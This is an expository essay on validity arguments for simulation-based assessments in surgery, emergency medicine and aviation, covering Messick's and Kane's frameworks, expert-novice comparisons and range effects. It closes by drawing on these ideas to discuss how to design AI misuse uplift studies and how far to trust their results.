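# Validity arguments for simulation-based performance assessment in medicine and aviation, and what they imply for AI misuse uplift studies

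## What do simulator tests, clinical exams and AI uplift studies have in common?

A simulation-based assessment is a test in which a person performs a task in an imitation of the real setting and an examiner or a machine scores the performance. Medicine and aviation both use such tests. A surgical trainee takes an exam that involves moving plastic pegs inside a box, an airline captain handles an engine failure on take-off in a flight simulator, and certifying bodies and airlines act on the results. In the past few years, researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence have begun to run similar tests, called uplift studies. They compare how well people do a task with access to an AI system and with other resources only. When the concern is misuse, the study uses a proxy task, which is a safe substitute for a harmful one.

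Assessors almost always use a simulated performance to estimate a real one. Cook and Hatala (2016) write in *Validation of educational assessments* that medical educators want to know how a learner would do in real life, and that the simulator is a surrogate. Observing the real event would be better, but this is usually impractical because the event is dangerous, rare or hidden. Hospitals don't let an untried trainee operate alone as a test. An examiner could sit behind a pilot for years and never see an engine fail. Much of a doctor's work happens in private, and an observer in the room might change it. AI misuse is dangerous, rare and hidden, since researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon and anyone seriously trying to make one will conceal the attempt.

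Simulator tests, clinical exams and AI uplift studies all test people on a substitute for the real task, then have to justify drawing conclusions about the real task from the results. Specialists call the strength of that justification validity, meaning how well evidence and reasoning support a particular interpretation or use of a score. Medical educators mostly judge validity with frameworks from the testing theorists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane.

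### The four assessments

In laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, the surgeon works through small incisions with long instruments while watching a screen. Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery (FLS) is an American programme that teaches and examines the basics. Its official description, *Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery*, sets out a manual exam of five tasks in a trainer box, scored for speed and precision. In one of them, peg transfer, the candidate grasps six plastic objects, passes each to the opposite forceps and places it on a pegboard, according to *FLS Skills Modules/Tasks*, a page from the Toronto hospital network UHN. The task doesn't look like an operation, but it is meant to reproduce two of the difficulties of one. According to SAGES, the surgical society behind the programme, the designers wanted surgeons to work from a single-lens picture, which flattens depth, and with instruments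 that pivot at the point of entry, so that the tip moves in the opposite direction to the hand.

The objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, is a circuit of short, scored stations, many of them with standardized patients, who are actors trained to portray the same medical case consistently. Ronald Harden and colleagues developed it in 1975, as *Assessment Methods in Medical Ultrasound Education* recounts. Candidates typically get 5 to 15 minutes at each station, and the aim is to get beyond what a candidate knows "to what they can do", as *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training* puts it. Taiwan's national exam is a typical example, with eight stations that use standardized patients and four that test practical procedures. Faculty members at each station fill in a checklist and also give an overall grade from poor to excellent, according to *The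 Impact of COVID-19 Pandemic on the Learning Outcomes of Medical Students*.

Airline pilots must regularly pass a proficiency check, which is normally valid for six months under the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) rule *ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*. The CAA's accompanying guidance, *AMC1 ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*, lists what the check covers. While an examiner watches, the pilot abandons a take-off, continues another after an engine fails at about the speed where stopping is no longer possible, flies approaches on instruments and lands with one engine out. The CAA wants this done in a simulator wherever possible, because such emergencies rarely arise in normal operations and staging them in the air is unacceptably risky. Pilots also take a separate line check once a year in the actual aircraft over a representative route, so they are tested on the real job,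 but only on routine flying.

Uplift studies are the newest of the three. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, describes the usual design in safety testing, in which one group gets AI tools and a control group gets only basic internet access. The comparison therefore measures what AI adds to internet search, which is less than it would add to no tools at all. "Uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that one research institute uses the term for any gain in human performance from AI, a government body ties it to harmful tasks, and OpenAI applies it to the improvement of one model over another, with no human participants.

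The most elaborate public example so far is the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In it, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a real biology laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 plus the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked on the same five tasks, which together model the procedure for building a virus from a known genetic sequence, without making a dangerous one. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Unlike someone attempting the whole procedure for real, participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they never combined the separate tasks into one continuous project. Where the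 concern is a toxin, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests that investigators could, as a substitute, measure how much of a non-toxic compound participants produce.

### Construct, criterion, reliability, correlation and base rate

A **construct** is the ability or quality that a score is meant to reflect. It can be harder to name than it seems. Cook and Hatala use the example of lumbar puncture, in which a doctor passes a needle into the lower back to draw spinal fluid. Someone testing new residents on it might want to measure their knowledge of its risks, their skill with the needle, or their teamwork during the procedure. Multiple-choice questions would suit the knowledge, a practice model the needle skill, and a staged emergency with a full team the teamwork. FLS similarly tests manual skill in the box and surgical judgement in an 80-question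 written paper.

The construct is harder to define for an uplift study, because it could be what the participant can do alone or what the participant and the AI can do together. If the AI would also be available during a real attempt, the joint ability seems the right construct, and it does not matter whether the participant has learned anything.

A **criterion** is the real-world result that a test is meant to predict. For the lumbar puncture test, it could be the rate of complications in patients or supervisors' ratings on the ward. The FLS programme explicitly names safer surgery and fewer complications. In aviation, the natural criterion is how a pilot handles a real emergency, but such data exist for few pilots. For AI misuse, it would be whether a person who set out to do harm succeeded, and no investigator can deliberately collect data on that.

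**Reliability** is the extent to which a candidate would get a similar result on another day, from another examiner, or on another sample of tasks. Cook and Hatala report that in medicine, performance on one task tends not to predict performance on the next, which is why an OSCE has so many stations. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review covering Germany, Austria and Switzerland, reports that good reliability is achievable with more than ten stations, though results vary widely between studies.

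Consistent results are not enough to justify using a test. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. But doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because levels often rise in men without cancer, leading to needless biopsies.

**Correlation** measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, on a scale from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect straight-line relation). Studies that compare test scores with a criterion usually report one, and it is easy to read too much into it. Suppose that test and criterion scores jointly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and correlate at 0.3. Of every 100 people in the top half on the test, about 60 will also be in the top half on the criterion, compared with 50 by chance. The formula for this share is ½ +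 arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation, so even a correlation of 0.5 gives only 67 in 100. An airline choosing among thousands of applicants can benefit from a 60–40 edge, but it is a weak basis for judging any one applicant.

Poor reliability also lowers observed correlations. In classical test theory, the expected observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.5, the test's reliability is 0.7 and the criterion's reliability is 0.5, the expected observed correlation is about 0.3. A low correlation may mean that the simulator measures the wrong thing, or only that the hospital's outcome data are noisy, and a reader cannot tell which from the correlation alone.

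The **base rate** is how often an outcome occurs in the group under study. When it is very low, even large differences between people are hard to see. If one surgeon's patients suffer a certain complication in 2% of operations and another's in 4%, the first has about a 36% chance of having no such complications in a year of 50 operations, and the second has about a 13% chance, so a year of records may not show which surgeon is better.

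The laboratory trial had the same difficulty. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only group would complete the core sequence of tasks, but only 5 of 76 people (6.6%) did. They later calculated that, at that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### Judging a person and comparing groups

Medical and aviation assessments judge individuals. The American Board of Surgery's *Booklet of Information* (2025) describes the board's main objective as judging the education, training and knowledge of surgeons. Its requirements for entering general surgery certification include Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery (FLS) and a record of at least 850 operations. Likewise, a pilot may not fly for an airline without a current proficiency check.

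An uplift study examines an AI system, so no participant passes or fails in that sense. The participants are closer to being part of the instrument. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* defines a randomized uplift study as a trial that assigns people to different conditions of AI access and measures the causal effect on an outcome. Hong and colleagues gave their participants pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf", and it did not matter whether any particular participant could keep cells alive.

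This changes which errors matter. A trainee who draws an unusually harsh examiner may fail undeservedly, and averaging across trainees doesn't correct that result. In a randomized comparison, harsh examiners and bad days affect both groups alike, and with enough participants their effects roughly cancel. A task too unreliable for licensing individuals could therefore still show a difference between groups. Conversely, a task that suits an exam may work poorly in a trial, because the spread in scores that helps examiners tell strong candidates from weak ones is noise that can hide a modest effect of AI.

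Cheating also causes a different problem in uplift studies. Examination boards worry about candidates who pass dishonestly, whereas *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that control participants in an uplift study might consult a commercial chatbot at home. That would normally make the AI look less helpful than it is.

A simulator exam tests the same resident who will later operate, but an uplift study tests volunteers in order to draw conclusions about other people. The people who concern governments and AI companies have harmful intentions and perhaps more time, money or training, and no investigator will recruit them. Hong and colleagues enrolled consenting adults from the Boston area, 81% of them undergraduates. Randomization makes the two groups in a study comparable with each other, but it doesn't make either group more like the people of concern.

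It also does not protect against a badly chosen task. A flaw that affects both groups equally may do little harm to the comparison, unless it makes the task so hard that almost everyone fails. A flaw that favours one group is worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns of outcome measures that cover only the part of performance the model makes easier. For instance, if investigators marked written plans, an AI that drafts fluent plans could produce a large difference between the groups even if its users did no better in the laboratory.

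## What makes a test score valid?

In 1937 the American psychologist Walter Bingham defined a test's validity as the correlation of its scores with "some other objective measure of that which the test is used to measure". *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* presents this as a common view at the time. The definition works only where such a measure exists. A flight school can compare test scores with course completion, but there is no objective measure of surgical judgement.

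Psychologists came to recognise three types of validity, which Cook and Hatala call the classical framework. A test had content validity if its tasks were a fair sample of the tasks that mattered. It had criterion validity if its scores tracked a definitive standard. Where no such standard existed, testers looked for construct validity, meaning that the scores matched the predictions of a theory of the underlying ability.

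### Messick's unified account

Dividing validity into three types let testers pick one and ignore the others. A licensing board might have experts approve its questions without checking whether the scores meant anything, while an employer might find that scores correlated with sales figures without ever looking at the questions. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, criticized this habit for decades. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) restated the view from his 1989 handbook chapter that validity is a single overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations of scores and the actions based on them. Expert approval and correlations with a criterion both inform that judgement, but neither can replace it.

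On this view, no test is valid in itself, because scores depend on who takes the test and under what conditions, as well as on the tasks. An interpretation that holds for surgical residents in Toronto may therefore fail for medical students in Taipei. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, called validity a matter of degree, which later findings can raise or lower.

Messick did not require any single form of evidence. Where a criterion study is impractical because samples are small, outcome records are unreliable or scores cover a narrow range, he allowed testers to rely more on other evidence, provided they could still make a compelling case. This matters a good deal for simulators because their users routinely face all three problems.

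### Five sources of evidence and two threats

Messick's 1995 article divides validity evidence into six aspects. Medical educators have adopted a version with five sources, from *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Three American associations, for educational research, psychology and educational measurement, publish the *Standards* jointly. The 2014 edition has no separate heading for Messick's sixth aspect, whether results hold across tasks, occasions and groups, and covers it mainly under internal structure and relations with other variables.

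A heart-ultrasound test gives an example of each source. In *Using Kane's validity framework to examine the implications of feedback* (Hodwitz, Rambihar and colleagues, 2025), 14 cardiology trainees in Toronto captured the standard views of the heart on a simulator and named the structures on the screen. Four raters scored the trainees and wrote comments.

**Content** evidence concerns how well the tasks match the construct. Three cardiologists cut an existing 88-item rating form to two questions for each standard view: whether the trainee could obtain the image, and whether they could identify the anatomy.

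**Response process** evidence concerns what candidates and examiners do during the test. A candidate might recall a memorised routine when the tester believes they are reasoning, or an examiner might reward confidence. In Toronto, three of the four raters worked from recordings, and one rater complained in an interview that the video hid what the trainees had struggled with.

**Internal structure** evidence concerns how the parts of the test relate to one another. The items on the ultrasound form had good internal consistency (0.84, where the maximum is 1), and agreement between raters was 0.91.

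**Relations with other variables** include any correlation with a criterion. The ultrasound scores correlated at 0.66 with an end-of-year echocardiography exam, but only 12 trainees took it, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The exam also tested knowledge rather than recording patient care.

**Consequences** are the effects of testing and of the decisions that follow. In interviews two weeks later, most trainees said the feedback had exposed gaps and prompted them to study. Some senior trainees got little from it, and one junior trainee could not follow the technical comments. Nobody measured whether the trainees scanned patients any better. Investigators often leave this source of evidence until last. *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* did so for its trauma simulator, in order to understand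 the tool's other properties first.

All this evidence helps a tester rule out two ways a score can mislead. Messick called the first **construct underrepresentation**, where the test leaves out something important. The ultrasound simulator could not produce one of the 12 standard views, so the investigators dropped that view from the test, and a trainee who was bad at it would lose no marks. The second is **construct-irrelevant variance**, where something other than the construct pushes scores up or down. Stiff simulator controls that feel nothing like a real probe would lower scores for reasons unrelated to ultrasound skill, particularly among people who had never used the machine. A trainee who had practised on the same machine with the same cases would score higher than their skill warranted.

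Messick thought that both threats were present in every assessment, and warned that the second needs particular care in realistic simulations, because candidates may respond to the many clues in a rich setting that have nothing to do with the skill. What counts as irrelevant depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Heavy reading demands distort a test of mathematical knowledge, but they are relevant if the aim is only to predict success in a job that needs both reading and mathematics.

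### Kane's four inferences

Messick's scheme lists the kinds of validity evidence but gives testers less help in choosing among them. Michael Kane, then at the testing organisation ACT, found the same gap in the 1985 edition of the Standards in his paper *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990). Sixteen of the edition's 25 standards on validity dealt with how to produce or report criterion evidence, but almost nothing explained when a tester needed it.

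Kane's approach to validation starts with how a score will be interpreted. The tester writes out the reasoning that leads from the score to a conclusion or decision, including its assumptions, and then gathers evidence on them. Kane's example was a college that uses an algebra test to place students in calculus or a remedial course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra and that the cut score falls in the right place. Less obviously, it assumes that the remedial course works. If it doesn't, even an excellent algebra test will place students in the wrong course.

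Kane developed the approach in a 1992 article, a 2006 handbook chapter and a 2013 paper, *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. The 1990 report describes a loose network of inferences. Medical educators use a later chain of four inferences, which *Validity argument for the VELC Test® score interpretations and uses*, a study of a language test, traces to a 1999 article by Kane, Terence Crooks and Allan Cohen. Cook and Hatala illustrate the chain with the lumbar puncture test, in which a rater watches a new resident work on a practice model and the programme decides whether the resident may try the procedure on a patient under supervision.

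1. **Scoring** takes the tester from a performance to a number. The checklist has to contain the steps that matter, and the rater has to understand it and apply it consistently.
2. **Generalization** leads from that number to how the resident would do across the whole test domain, meaning all the simulated punctures the programme might have set. Evidence includes the number and variety of attempts, for example on models with different body shapes, and the reliability of the scores.
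3. **Extrapolation** leads from the test domain to real life. Ideally the scores would correlate with a criterion such as complications in patients.
4. The **decision** inference, which many authors call implications, leads from that estimate to action. The programme needs evidence that acting on the scores does some good, such as fewer complications in the year after it introduces the test.

Each step depends on the ones before it, and a strong step does not compensate for a weak one. This is stricter than Messick's overall judgement, in which ample evidence of one kind might partly make up for a lack of another.

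The list of claims and assumptions is the **interpretation-use argument**. The tester writes it before gathering evidence, much as a scientist states a hypothesis before an experiment. The validity argument is the case the tester then makes from that evidence. Kane's main practical rule for gathering evidence is to test the most doubtful assumptions first. Otherwise, researchers tend to collect the easiest data, which for a simulator usually come from inside the simulation laboratory.

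The validity argument for a test depends on the decision its scores will inform. Cook and Hatala judge that published evidence gives reasonable support for using one lumbar puncture checklist to decide who may attempt the procedure under supervision. They conclude that the same evidence would not be enough to certify neurologists to perform it alone. For that, a hospital would need a wider sample of cases, a closer link to real performance, and evidence that passing distinguishes competent neurologists from the others.

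### A certification exam for paramedics

In Ontario, new paramedics need certification from a hospital-based oversight programme before they can start work. *Applying Kane's validity framework to a simulation based assessment of clinical competence* (Tavares, Brydges and colleagues, 2017) examined the test that decides who is certified. Each of 125 candidates completed seven 12-minute stations, managing a complete emergency case at each one with an actor or a mannequin as the patient. Two raters per station scored seven dimensions of performance, including decision-making and communication, and candidates had to reach the cut score on every dimension to pass. The interpretation-use argument made two main claims, that scores show readiness for entry-level practice and that they predict performance with real patients. Tavares and colleagues broke these claims down into eight assumptions.

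The evidence supported the scoring inference. The reliability between raters, averaged across seven stations, was 0.91, whereas the reliability of a single rater's mark at a single station would have been only 0.42.

The scores generalized fairly well. The cases covered 58 of 69 relevant national competencies and 14 of 17 skills, but only 7 of 13 medical directives (the standing orders under which paramedics treat patients). To estimate how well scores would generalize to new cases, Tavares and colleagues separated the variation in ratings by source. Stable differences between candidates had a variance of 0.171. Averaging over stations, raters and dimensions left noise with a variance of about 0.073. Reliability, the stable share of the total variance, was therefore 0.171 / (0.171 + 0.073), or 0.70. They estimated that reaching 0.80 would take about 11 stations.

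Extrapolation was the weakest inference. Tavares and colleagues followed 107 successful candidates through their first 210 days and 24,880 patient contacts. Software scanned the patient records for departures from medical directives, such as a wrong dose. Staff reviewed the flagged cases and confirmed 198 errors, or 1.85 per paramedic. If the exam predicted errors, high scorers should have made clearly fewer. The correlations between scores on the seven dimensions and the number of errors ranged from −0.12 to −0.01, and none was statistically significant. For errors as a share of patient contacts, the correlations ranged from −0.05 to zero.

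One possible explanation is that the exam doesn't measure whatever prevents errors. Another is range restriction, meaning that the successful candidates were too alike for differences to show. Only eight people failed, so the exam itself can't have made the group much more alike. Earlier selection may have, because all the candidates had already finished their training, obtained a government certificate and received a provisional job offer.

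A rough calculation suggests that the error count was also an unreliable measure. If each paramedic made errors at random at a steady personal rate, chance alone would produce a variance equal to the mean, 1.85. The observed variance was about 2.6, so only about 30% of it could reflect lasting differences between paramedics. With an error count that noisy and an exam reliability of 0.70, a true correlation of −0.5 would show up as only about −0.2. The study therefore does not support the claim that the exam predicts errors, but it falls well short of refuting it. Earlier studies by the same group found that exam scores did correlate with ratings of paramedics at work, although the raters in both settings used the same scale.

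Tavares and colleagues judged the evidence on the decision inference favourable because error rates were low and no worse than among paramedics who had passed an older exam (1.8 errors per person against 2.1, a difference that chance could explain). This is weak support for the pass-fail rule. Showing that failing people protects patients would require letting failed candidates practise and counting their errors, which would be unethical.

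The team narrowed its claim, concluding that the exam could be used to judge competence at entry to practice but not to predict error rates. Kane's approach allows this revision, which is better than pretending the prediction succeeded. Still, a hospital might reasonably wonder what "competence" means if it has no visible connection with making fewer mistakes.

### Does the attribute have to exist?

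Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden think that this tradition has made validity too complicated. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004) they argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, since temperature exists and a higher temperature makes the mercury rise. Validity is then a fact about the test that doesn't depend on what anyone believes, whereas Messick had defined it as a judgement. Under his definition, a persuasive case for a worthless test would seem to make its scores valid until somebody found the mistake.

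They were also unconvinced by correlations, because many things correlate without one measuring the other. They wanted an account of how the attribute produces the response. This is a fair criticism of simulator studies, because investigators who report that scores rise with seniority have seldom worked out how a candidate's thinking or movements produce the score.

The question for the paramedic exam is whether paramedic competence is anything more than a collection of separate skills. The ratings give some reason to doubt that it is. Stable differences between candidates explained 11% of the variation in individual ratings, while 20% came from particular candidates doing better or worse at particular stations.

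One reply is that a tester need not claim that a single attribute exists. A score can simply summarise how well someone performs across a range of tasks, with no theory about the cause. *Expanding Kane's argument-based validity framework* (Dai, Vu and colleagues, 2024) notes that Kane did not allow testers to turn an observed regularity in performance into a trait merely by assuming that the trait exists. A tester who only summarises performance therefore does not have to meet Borsboom's first condition, but Kane too would require evidence from a tester who claims to measure a trait.

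Another reply is that causation does not settle what people most need to know. The prostate-specific antigen test comes close to meeting both conditions, yet it is a poor way to screen healthy men. Borsboom and his colleagues would accept this but say it concerns the test's use, not its validity.

### Do consequences belong to validity?

The longest-running dispute in the field is whether to keep a test's validity separate from the question of how it should be used. Messick (1979), in *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*, separated them fairly clearly. He held that science can answer whether a test measures what people say it measures, but that whether to use it in a given way is an ethical question that depends on the likely social consequences. By 1995 he had put both under validity, arguing that labels such as "competence" already carry value judgements and that it is better to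 make those judgements explicit.

In his view, bad consequences do not by themselves make a use of a test invalid, though critics sometimes read him more broadly. Suppose one group of candidates fails a simulator exam more often than another. This is a problem for social policy if the groups really differ in the skill being tested, but a problem of validity if the cause is a flaw in the test, such as instructions in needlessly difficult English. The Standards took much the same position in 2014, while defining validity in terms of "interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests".

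That definition still combines what a score means with how people use it. *Defining and distinguishing validity* calls these two concerns incompatible and proposes to justify them separately. The paramedic exam shows the appeal of separating them. If it measured skill perfectly but failed so many people that rural ambulances had no crews, the scores would still mean what they had meant before, and the sensible response would be to change the policy.

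Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the joint definition. She argues that people design tests for particular purposes, so a tester cannot sensibly assess what scores mean first and consider their use later. She also warns that if specialists now narrow "valid" to a technical meaning, courts and policy-makers will still take it as permission to use a test, because specialists have taught them to ask whether a test is valid.

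Kane covers the interpretation of a score and its use in one argument but judges them separately. Harmful consequences can make a use unacceptable without discrediting the interpretation, and evidence for the interpretation does not justify the use. This seems the most workable approach for simulators because a hospital can accept that a score reflects skill with a needle and still require separate evidence that a pass-fail rule protects patients.

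### Is Kane's framework too hard to use?

Several research teams have reported difficulty applying Kane's ideas. Carol Chapelle responded in *Validity argument for language assessment* (2012) that Kane asks researchers only to state the proposed interpretation and use in some detail, then evaluate how plausible they are. Chapelle had helped build such an argument for a major test of English and found that it gave the research a clear plan.

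The steps are simple to state, but applying the rule about the weakest assumption takes judgement. Tavares and colleagues found the framework useful overall, but reported that they struggled to decide which assumptions were weakest and had no firm benchmark for calling a result favourable. They point other researchers to four considerations from the psychologist Lee Cronbach: how uncertain the assumption is, how much a study would reveal, what the study would cost, and how much the answer would matter to the people who use the test.

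Messick's more basic worry was that a tester can leave something out of the argument and so never test it. He found such an omission in Kane's own algebra example. The placement test used a total score, which lets strength in one skill hide weakness in another, and Kane had not asked whether that was appropriate. Messick therefore recommended his six aspects as a checklist for catching gaps. More recently, *Bridging Validity Frameworks in Assessment* proposed a formal match between Messick's sources of evidence and Kane's inferences. Much of the matching is straightforward. Reliability figures are evidence of internal structure for Messick and mostly support generalization for Kane, while correlations with ward performance are evidence of relations with other variables for Messick and support extrapolation for Kane.

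Hodwitz and colleagues also object to the common practice of treating the four inferences as steps to complete in sequence. Their ultrasound test was meant to give trainees feedback, and nobody passed or failed, so they concentrated on whether the comments were accurate and whether trainees learned from them. They spent little effort on generalization, which was reasonable because an unrepresentative set of views does limited harm when the only result is advice. A licensing board would have to give generalization more attention.

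Dai and colleagues argue that Kane's four inferences are too few, because researchers put different things under the same heading, which makes their studies hard to compare. They recommend a seven-part version from language testing, which begins with domain description, where the tester studies the real job before designing any tasks. It adds an explanation step, where the tester must show that scores reflect the intended construct, which partly meets Borsboom's demand. It also splits Kane's last inference into decisions and consequences.

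The seven-part version takes more work than Kane's four inferences, but it can expose a gap that the four leave hidden. *Competency of novice anesthesia residents in performing trans thoracic echocardiography*, a trial of ultrasound training, covers all four inferences in a single paragraph. To support extrapolation, it cites the test's use of clinically relevant cases. In the seven-part version, realistic cases count only as domain description. Supporting extrapolation would have required comparing the residents' test performance with their scans of real patients.

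## If experts outscore novices, is the test valid?

Comparing simulator scores with results in real patients requires access to wards or hospital records and often years of follow-up. Most researchers who study medical simulators use an easier method, the known-groups comparison. They give the test to groups that ought to differ in the skill, usually experts and novices, and check whether the scores differ. Cook and Hatala report that 73% of studies of simulation-based assessment include such a comparison.

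Comparing experts with novices is cheap and quick because an investigator at a teaching hospital can find students and senior surgeons in the same building and test each of them once. The comparison also needs few participants. If the average expert scores two standard deviations (the usual measure of spread within a group) above the average novice, seven people in each group give a better than 90% chance of a statistically significant result.

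Experts nearly always outscore novices, partly because the groups are so far apart in experience and partly because investigators can discard items that don't separate them. In *Development and validation of clinical performance assessment in simulated medical emergencies*, Erdogan, Dong and colleagues (2016) scored 11 clinicians with intensive-care training and seven without it on a checklist of critical actions. The less experienced group more often took the patient's temperature (5 of 7, against 5 of 11) and examined the skin. The team dropped both items from the final checklist because the results did not fit the assumption that experienced clinicians do better. Dropping them may improve the checklist, but the same 18 people's scores can't then be used as evidence that it works. According to *Validating the virtual*, investigators of an ultrasound simulator likewise counted a metric as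 having validity evidence if it separated experts from novices at the usual significance threshold.

### The AneurysmBox study

An aneurysm is a bulge in the wall of an artery. Surgeons can treat one in the brain by opening the skull and closing the neck of the bulge with a small clip. Doctors increasingly treat aneurysms from inside the blood vessel instead, so trainee neurosurgeons get little practice at clipping. They can rehearse on the AneurysmBox, a £500 model brain made of silicone and resin.

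Ahmed, Muirhead and colleagues (2023), in *A synthetic model simulator for intracranial aneurysm clipping*, recruited 28 surgeons from several British centres. The ten experts had all clipped an aneurysm as the lead surgeon, with a median of 60 such operations and 13.5 years in neurosurgery. The 18 novices had never done so, and had spent a median of about five months in neurosurgical training. The team chose groups this far apart in experience to maximise the chance of finding a difference.

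Each surgeon clipped one aneurysm under an operating microscope. Five neurosurgeons, who didn't know whose work they were watching, scored the last minute of video before the clip went on. On a 30-point scale of general surgical technique, the median expert scored 27 and the median novice 14.5. On a 20-point scale that the team wrote for this operation, the medians were 18 and 9. Gaps that large would very rarely arise by chance.

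The surgeons also wore a glove that measured how hard the thumb pressed on the instrument. Earlier research had found that experts use less force, but here the median forces were almost the same, at 3.8 newtons for experts and 4.0 for novices. Ahmed and colleagues attributed this to the model, which is stiffer than a real brain and has to be pulled harder. Only two of the ten experts agreed that the model felt realistic.

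The team concluded that the AneurysmBox had good construct validity. Their explanation for the glove result is plausible, but it counts against that conclusion. If the model is too stiff to reveal gentle handling, its scores leave out a skill that is important in brain surgery. Messick called this construct underrepresentation. The glove result is also uncertain, because with 10 experts and 18 novices, the study had less than a one in four chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

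### What else differs between the groups?

A surgeon with 13 years' experience differs from one with five months' in many ways besides skill at clipping aneurysms. The expert is older, probably more confident, and much more familiar with the microscope and the instruments. Any of these could have raised the scores. Smooth handling of the equipment might look much like surgical skill in a minute of microscope video.

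David Cook made this objection at length in 2015. The general problem is confounding, meaning that several explanations fit the same result. One example is the "grey hair index", which *Learning to diagnose collaboratively* explains: experts are also likelier to have grey hair, so a measure of greyness would separate them from novices too. (That study, of a simulation for medical students, acknowledges the criticism but still bases much of its own validity argument on comparing experts with novices.)

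Cook and Hatala give a more realistic example. Suppose a test meant to measure suturing actually measures only sterile technique. Senior doctors would still outscore medical students, because they are better at both. An investigator who saw only the scores might conclude that the test measured suturing.

Cook therefore regarded a difference between experts and novices as necessary but never sufficient for validity. A failed comparison is much stronger evidence than a successful one. In an invented example, a sound test would separate the groups 98% of the time, and a test of the wrong skill would do so 90% of the time. Someone who initially gives the test a 50% chance of being sound should raise that to 52% if the groups differ and lower it to 17% if they don't.

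### How two groups produce a correlation of 0.71

Researchers sometimes report the gap between experts and novices as a correlation, which can make it look like much stronger evidence than it is. If 50 experts and 50 novices have average scores two points apart, and the standard deviation within each group is one point, then each group's average is one point from the overall average. The gap between the groups adds 1² = 1 to the total variance, and the spread within them adds another 1. Group membership therefore accounts for half of the variance, and its correlation with the score is √½, or about 0.71. For any two groups of equal size and equal spread, *r* = *d*/√(*d*² + 4), where *d* is the gap between their averages in within-group standard deviations.

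Now suppose that within each group the scores are pure luck, so the best surgeon among the experts is as likely to come last as first. The calculation doesn't change, so the correlation is still 0.71. The test would be useless to a programme director choosing between two residents in the same year, even though its correlation is higher than the 0.66 between the Toronto ultrasound scores and a later exam.

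The difference between experts and novices can also affect other statistics, as the AneurysmBox study shows. Ahmed and colleagues supported their new scale by showing that it ranked the 28 surgeons much as the established scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But if both scales put every expert above every novice and agreed about nothing else, the rank correlation with groups of 10 and 18 would still be about 0.69. Most of the agreement could therefore have come from separating senior surgeons from beginners, which can be done from a staff list without a test.

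### Range enhancement

Range restriction may have weakened the correlations in the paramedic study by Tavares and colleagues. Comparing experts with novices has the opposite effect, inflating the estimated effect size because the participants vary more in performance than the population of interest does. McAbee (2018) calls this wider variation **range enhancement** in *Statistical and Methodological Considerations for Research on Expertise*.

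For example, suppose that skill and test scores are normally distributed and correlate at 0.3 among all surgeons. If an investigator tests only the most and least skilled quarters, the expected correlation rises to about 0.39. With only the top and bottom tenths, it rises to about 0.49. Skill then appears to explain 24% of the variation in scores, up from 9%, even though the test is no better.

*Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) shows that reliability can be inflated in the same way. In its example, a 15-item scale has a reliability of 0.81 in the whole population and only 0.35 within either the top or the bottom quarter. Pooling only those two quarters gives 0.88. The agreement between raters in the AneurysmBox study, 0.93 on one scale and 0.95 on the other, also came from pooling two groups far apart in experience. It would probably be lower among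 surgeons with similar experience.

Preacher and colleagues accept that comparing extremes is an efficient way to detect a relationship, but they object to using it to estimate the relationship's strength. Statisticians can correct the inflated estimates, but Pustejovsky (2013), in *Converting from d to r to z*, shows that the correction depends on where in the full range the groups were cut. Investigators who recruit whichever students and consultants are available rarely know where those cuts fall.

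### When a checklist penalizes expertise

Testing only novices and experts also hides how people in between score. Scores might rise from student to resident and then level off or fall among specialists, which a comparison of students with specialists could miss.

This concern arose in practice with OSCE checklists, on which an examiner or standardized patient ticks off each question and step. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) found that checklist scores did not rise with expertise as they should.

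One likely reason is that many checklists reward thoroughness. On a 20-item checklist for a patient with chest pain, for example, a student who has memorised a routine can ask all 20 questions and get full marks, perhaps without knowing what the answers mean. An experienced doctor shows better judgement by recognising the pattern after six questions and asking two more to rule out the dangerous alternatives, but scores only 8.

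Candidates can also adapt to how they expect to be marked. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* describes an earlier study in which students who expected a checklist did better on the checklist and worse on broader ratings of their performance.

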